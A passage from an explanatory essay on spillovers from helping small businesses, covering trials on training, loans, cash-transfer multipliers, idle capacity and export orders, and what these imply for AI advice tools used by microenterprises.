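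Three years later, the invited women's weekly sales were 18% higher and their profits 15% higher than those of women in the markets without training. Their untrained neighbours did about as well as women in the markets without training. There was weak evidence after one year that the neighbours were selling less, but not after three.

Sales totals for whole markets also suggest that the trained women did not simply take their neighbours' customers, which would have left total sales almost unchanged. If just over half of the women sold 18% more and the rest were unaffected, a market's sales would rise by about 10%. The measured rise was 14%. Total profit rose by 9%, though that could be chance. A census in the fourth year found no sign that male owners were worse off either.

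About half of the extra sales came from more customers and half from each customer spending more. Trained women were more likely to have added a new product and to open at a set time each day, which only a third of the other women did. Almost every woman who had added a product named a different one, from garlic to hair oil to fertiliser. Trained women did not charge lower prices. The median owner said that fellow traders made up between 26% and 50% of her customers, so a woman who earned more could spend some of it at another trader's business.

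Some of this money must have come from somewhere else, such as shops in the next town. McKenzie and Puerto checked for this by leaving out markets within 5 km of another market, and the results held.

This trial also found one of the clearest signs of reinvestment in any trial of small firms. By the third year the trained women held more stock and equipment, although they had not borrowed more, and their gain in profit was larger than after one year. Reinvested profit probably explains this. But the gain was only $2.60 a week, which McKenzie and Puerto call "not transformative", and part of it was pay for working longer hours. At that rate, the gain would take about a year and a half to cover the course's cost of roughly $200 for each woman invited, which a donor had paid.

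The new products may matter for AI advice, because a market grows when its stalls become less alike. In the Kenyan AI trial, weaker owners who were given the adviser turned to discounts and advertising, while stronger owners made changes specific to their trade. Discounts and advertising may mostly take customers from other stalls, and the trade-specific changes may create new business, but this is conjecture because the trial did not measure effects on neighbours. It is also unknown whether owners who ask the same assistant for a new product idea get different ideas.

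### Loans in Chinese markets

A trial in China found the opposite for owners. Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, studied 78 markets in one city in Jiangxi province, each a cluster of shops in one line of trade, such as building materials. A bank had introduced a business loan that needed no collateral. In some markets, a loan officer visited firms every month for a year to explain the loan and help with the forms. He visited 80% of the firms in 37 markets, half in 10 markets and none in the other 31.

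The visits raised a firm's sales by about 10%. But visits to all of its competitors lowered its sales by about 9%, so visiting every firm in a market would barely have raised total sales. Profits followed the same pattern. Borrowers used the money to renovate, add products and find cheaper suppliers, and their customers reported better service and lower prices. In the published abstract, Cai and Szeidl call the gains for firms as a group "nondetectable" but say that customers clearly gained.

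The loan's estimated return to the borrower was about 74% a year, most of which came out of competitors' profits. The estimated gain to society as a whole was about 60% a year, nearly all of it through better and cheaper shopping. The second figure depends on an estimate, taken from other research, of how readily customers switch between shops.

These firms averaged nine workers and made about $84,000 a year, so they were much larger than microenterprises. Even so, Cai and Szeidl suggest that business stealing may help explain the high returns to capital found in trials in poor countries, including Sri Lanka. If a slightly better shop draws many customers from its rivals, a small improvement can earn its owner a lot. The Sri Lankan return would then be a good guide to what one grant winner can earn, but would overstate what a whole street could earn by investing together. De Mel and colleagues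 looked for effects on neighbours, using the number of nearby grant winners in the same trade. But their lottery picked individual owners, not whole markets, so it could not directly show the return to a whole street.

The two trials probably had different results because their markets differed. In the Chinese trial, a shop had around sixteen rivals in the same market selling the same main product, and its owner spent little of the profit there. The Kenyan markets had few products, irregular hours and traders who bought from one another, so they had more room to grow. Ten identical snack stalls seem closer to the Chinese case, while a village market where nobody sells garlic seems closer to the Kenyan one.

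Cai and Szeidl also found that firms gained customers when nearby shops that sold different things got the visits, probably because shoppers looked around. News of the loan spread only between neighbours who did not compete. A savings group that buys tools together might therefore do better if its members sell different things, because they would bring each other customers and have no reason to keep good advice to themselves.

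### Why a gift of $1 can add more than $1

Neighbours can also gain from each other's spending, as the Kenyan traders did. The best evidence on how much they gain comes from rural western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households between 2014 and 2017. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) randomised both which of 653 villages received the money and how many villages in each small area did. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly. At their peak, the transfers were worth about 15% of a year's local output.

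Eighteen months after the cash transfers began, households that received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mostly because they earned more in wages. Firms' revenue rose by 65% in villages that received cash and by 48% in villages that did not. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

Economists measure such effects with a local multiplier, the total rise in local income divided by the money that came in. When a family receives $100, it spends most of it, and Egger and colleagues estimate that about $76 becomes income for people nearby. If those people spend in the same way, the next round adds 76% of $76, or $58, and the one after that adds $44. The rounds add up to

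0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

times the gift. The trial's own estimates, which follow spending and income over 29 months, come to about 2.5. They are imprecise, and neither measure on its own could rule out a multiplier below 1 at the usual standard of evidence.

Each round is smaller than the last, and the tenth adds only about $6. So the multiplier describes a one-off gain, possibly a large one, and local income stops rising unless new money keeps arriving from outside. Ten stallholders who sell only to each other's families have no outside money coming in. But the multiplier softens one conclusion from the growth formula, which treats profit that the household spends as lost to growth. That profit is lost to the owner's business, but much of it becomes sales for other businesses.

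### Stalls that wait for customers

Firms met all this extra demand with hardly any new investment. The estimated rise in equipment spending was small and could have been due to chance, though firms did hold somewhat more stock. Egger and colleagues speculate that many firms had idle capacity. For example, a mill owner who spends most of the day waiting for customers can grind twice as much grain without another mill or worker.

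Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, went on to measure this idle capacity at 5,380 firms in the same rural area and in four busy markets in Nairobi. The average rural firm had about one customer an hour. Surveyors quietly watched workers at some of the firms, and asked owners what it would cost to produce 10% more:

| Place | Share of time workers were busy | Firms that could produce 10% more at no extra cost |
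|---|---|---|
| Rural villages | 48% | 29% |
| Rural markets | 62% | 40% |
| Nairobi markets | 85% | 3% |

Firms where the owner works alone had the most idle time. An owner can't hire half a person or buy half a mill, so she has to keep the whole stall open even for a few customers. Walker and colleagues built a model of the area based on this fact. It gave a multiplier of 1.5, which is lower than the trial's estimate but within its range of error. The model gave smaller multipliers for cities, where firms are busier and would raise their prices sooner.

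An owner who already spends half the day waiting for customers earns nothing extra from a faster machine. She could earn much more with a tool that brings in customers, because she can serve them with the time and equipment she already has.

But some of those customers may come from competing sellers. In Kim and VanVuren's model of a cash programme in Malawi (*Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, 2026), a seller finds buyers only while she is open. When sellers stay open longer, they compete for the same buyers, so the extra hours add less to total output than to each seller's own income. The model predicts a multiplier of 1.83 for Malawi, which the trial's final survey will test. The same competition may have affected the trained Kenyan women's gains, since they also kept longer hours, although their neighbours showed no lasting loss.

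### Customers from outside

A business that sells to people elsewhere brings new money into its area without taking its neighbours' customers. David Atkin, Amit Khandelwal and Adam Osman reported in 2017 on a trial of such sales by small rug workshops in Egypt. A lottery gave some workshops the chance to weave rugs for buyers in rich countries, through a local trader who passed on the orders. Those workshops' profits were 16% to 26% higher than the others'.

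The weavers with foreign orders also produced less per hour, because foreign buyers wanted better rugs. To find out whether these weavers had become more skilled or were just taking more care, the researchers asked all the weavers to make the same rug with the same materials on the same loom. Those with foreign orders made a better rug in the same time. Their quality had improved most on the points that buyers and the trader had advised them on.

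In the growth formula, selling to new customers had raised A, whereas the loop starts with a better tool and adds customers afterwards. For workshops like these, a foreign order seems to have been more useful to start with than a better tool, but they did not have to pay to find one, because a charity and the trader had found the foreign buyers.

An AI assistant could plausibly do some of that work by translating messages, photographing and describing goods for a foreign shop, or explaining a buyer's complaint. Nobody appears to have tested whether this wins small workshops any orders. Even if it did, those orders might be taken from other workshops. *Firm-to-firm Access in Production Networks* (Cai, Lin and Szeidl, 2025) describes a trial designed around this problem. It randomly connects suppliers with business clients in the same city to measure how much of the resulting trade is new and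 how much is diverted from other firms.

If a tailor gained $10 a month in profit from customers abroad and spent it locally, her neighbours' incomes would rise by $15 a month with a multiplier of 1.5, or $25 with a multiplier of 2.5. Those multipliers come from large, one-time gifts in a poor rural area, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of a small, regular flow of money.

### Credit for a whole economy

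Money that borrowers spend can reach people who never borrow, an effect most microcredit trials can't measure. The 2010 ban that ended the Hyderabad loans covered all of Andhra Pradesh, and lenders' losses there forced them to cut lending in other states too. In a 2021 paper, Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan compared districts elsewhere in India whose lenders had many loans in Andhra Pradesh with districts whose lenders had few. Borrowers in both groups of districts had kept repaying, so they did not cause the difference in new lending.

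Where credit shrank more, casual workers' daily wages fell, as did households' wage earnings and spending. Wages fell most in services and other work that serves local customers, and less in farming, whose crops can be sold elsewhere. This pattern suggests that borrowers had been spending money at local businesses, which needed fewer workers once credit shrank. Credit cuts were not randomly assigned, but the lenders' losses in a distant state are a fairly convincing substitute for random assignment.

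These results may partly explain why trials such as the one in Hyderabad found small effects. If borrowers in one neighbourhood hire workers and buy goods from the next neighbourhood, both gain, and comparing the two misses the shared gain. But Breza and Kinnan measured the effects of losing credit, which may hurt more than new credit helps, since families had already planned around the loans.

In a 2021 paper, Francisco Buera, Joseph Kaboski and Yongseok Shin modeled the effects of offering small loans to entrepreneurs across a whole country. In the model, more people run businesses and hire workers, so wages rise and most of the population gains. Yet income per head hardly changes. The loans move capital to more capable owners, which raises productivity, but higher wages also shift income from rich entrepreneurs, who save a lot, to workers, who save little. The country therefore builds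 up less capital, which cancels most of the gain from higher productivity.

The same thing could happen with a tool that made every small business more productive. Owners who expanded would compete for helpers as well as customers, so some of the tool's benefit would go to helpers as higher wages. That would be good for poor people in general, but it would slow the loop, because owners would have less profit to reinvest and helpers would probably spend most of their extra pay.

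### When larger firms use the same AI

The ten stalls competed only with each other, but supermarkets and online sellers can use the same assistant. No trial has measured what happens to microenterprises when larger rivals adopt AI, so most of what follows is conjecture based on related evidence.

Few owners will have the tool to themselves for long. Most of the digitally connected women in Malik and colleagues' survey already used AI, so many of them are probably past the stage where one stall gains $15 a month because its competitors don't have AI. Bigger firms can also afford the tool more easily. The $7.50 a month is 5% of the snack seller's income but 0.05% of the income of a shop that makes $15,000 a month. A big shop also has sales records for the AI to use and the money to act on a good suggestion.

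Distance protects many small businesses from larger competitors. In the Kenyan villages, 88% of firms' customers came from the same village or a few nearby, and most people there walk to the nearest market. People have to buy haircuts, hot meals and clothing repairs close to home, but cloth, soap and phone accessories can come from farther away. A seller who finds new buyers for those goods online therefore also competes with sellers who buy in bulk. The isolation that leaves a stall idle for half the day also keeps larger firms away, and cheap online selling would weaken both effects.

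When an owner sells through a platform, the platform can charge for the help that AI gives her. Suppose a platform adds a chatbot like the one in the online retail experiments, and a seller with $300 of sales a month gains $27 in sales and $14 in profit, as in the earlier example. If the platform then raised its commission by four percentage points, it would take $13 of that profit. A seller with several platforms to choose from could leave, but one whose customers and reviews are all on a single site would find it hard to do so. The experiments measured sales, so they do not show how the platform and its sellers would divide the gain.

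The company behind the assistant could also take a share of the gains. If the free version disappeared and the snack seller had to pay $20 a month, she would lose $5 a month even if no other stall on her street had the tool. Competition between AI companies makes this less likely, just as competition between stalls passes savings on to customers. Profit tends to go to whoever has the fewest rivals, so a stallholder on a busy street is usually poorly placed to keep it.
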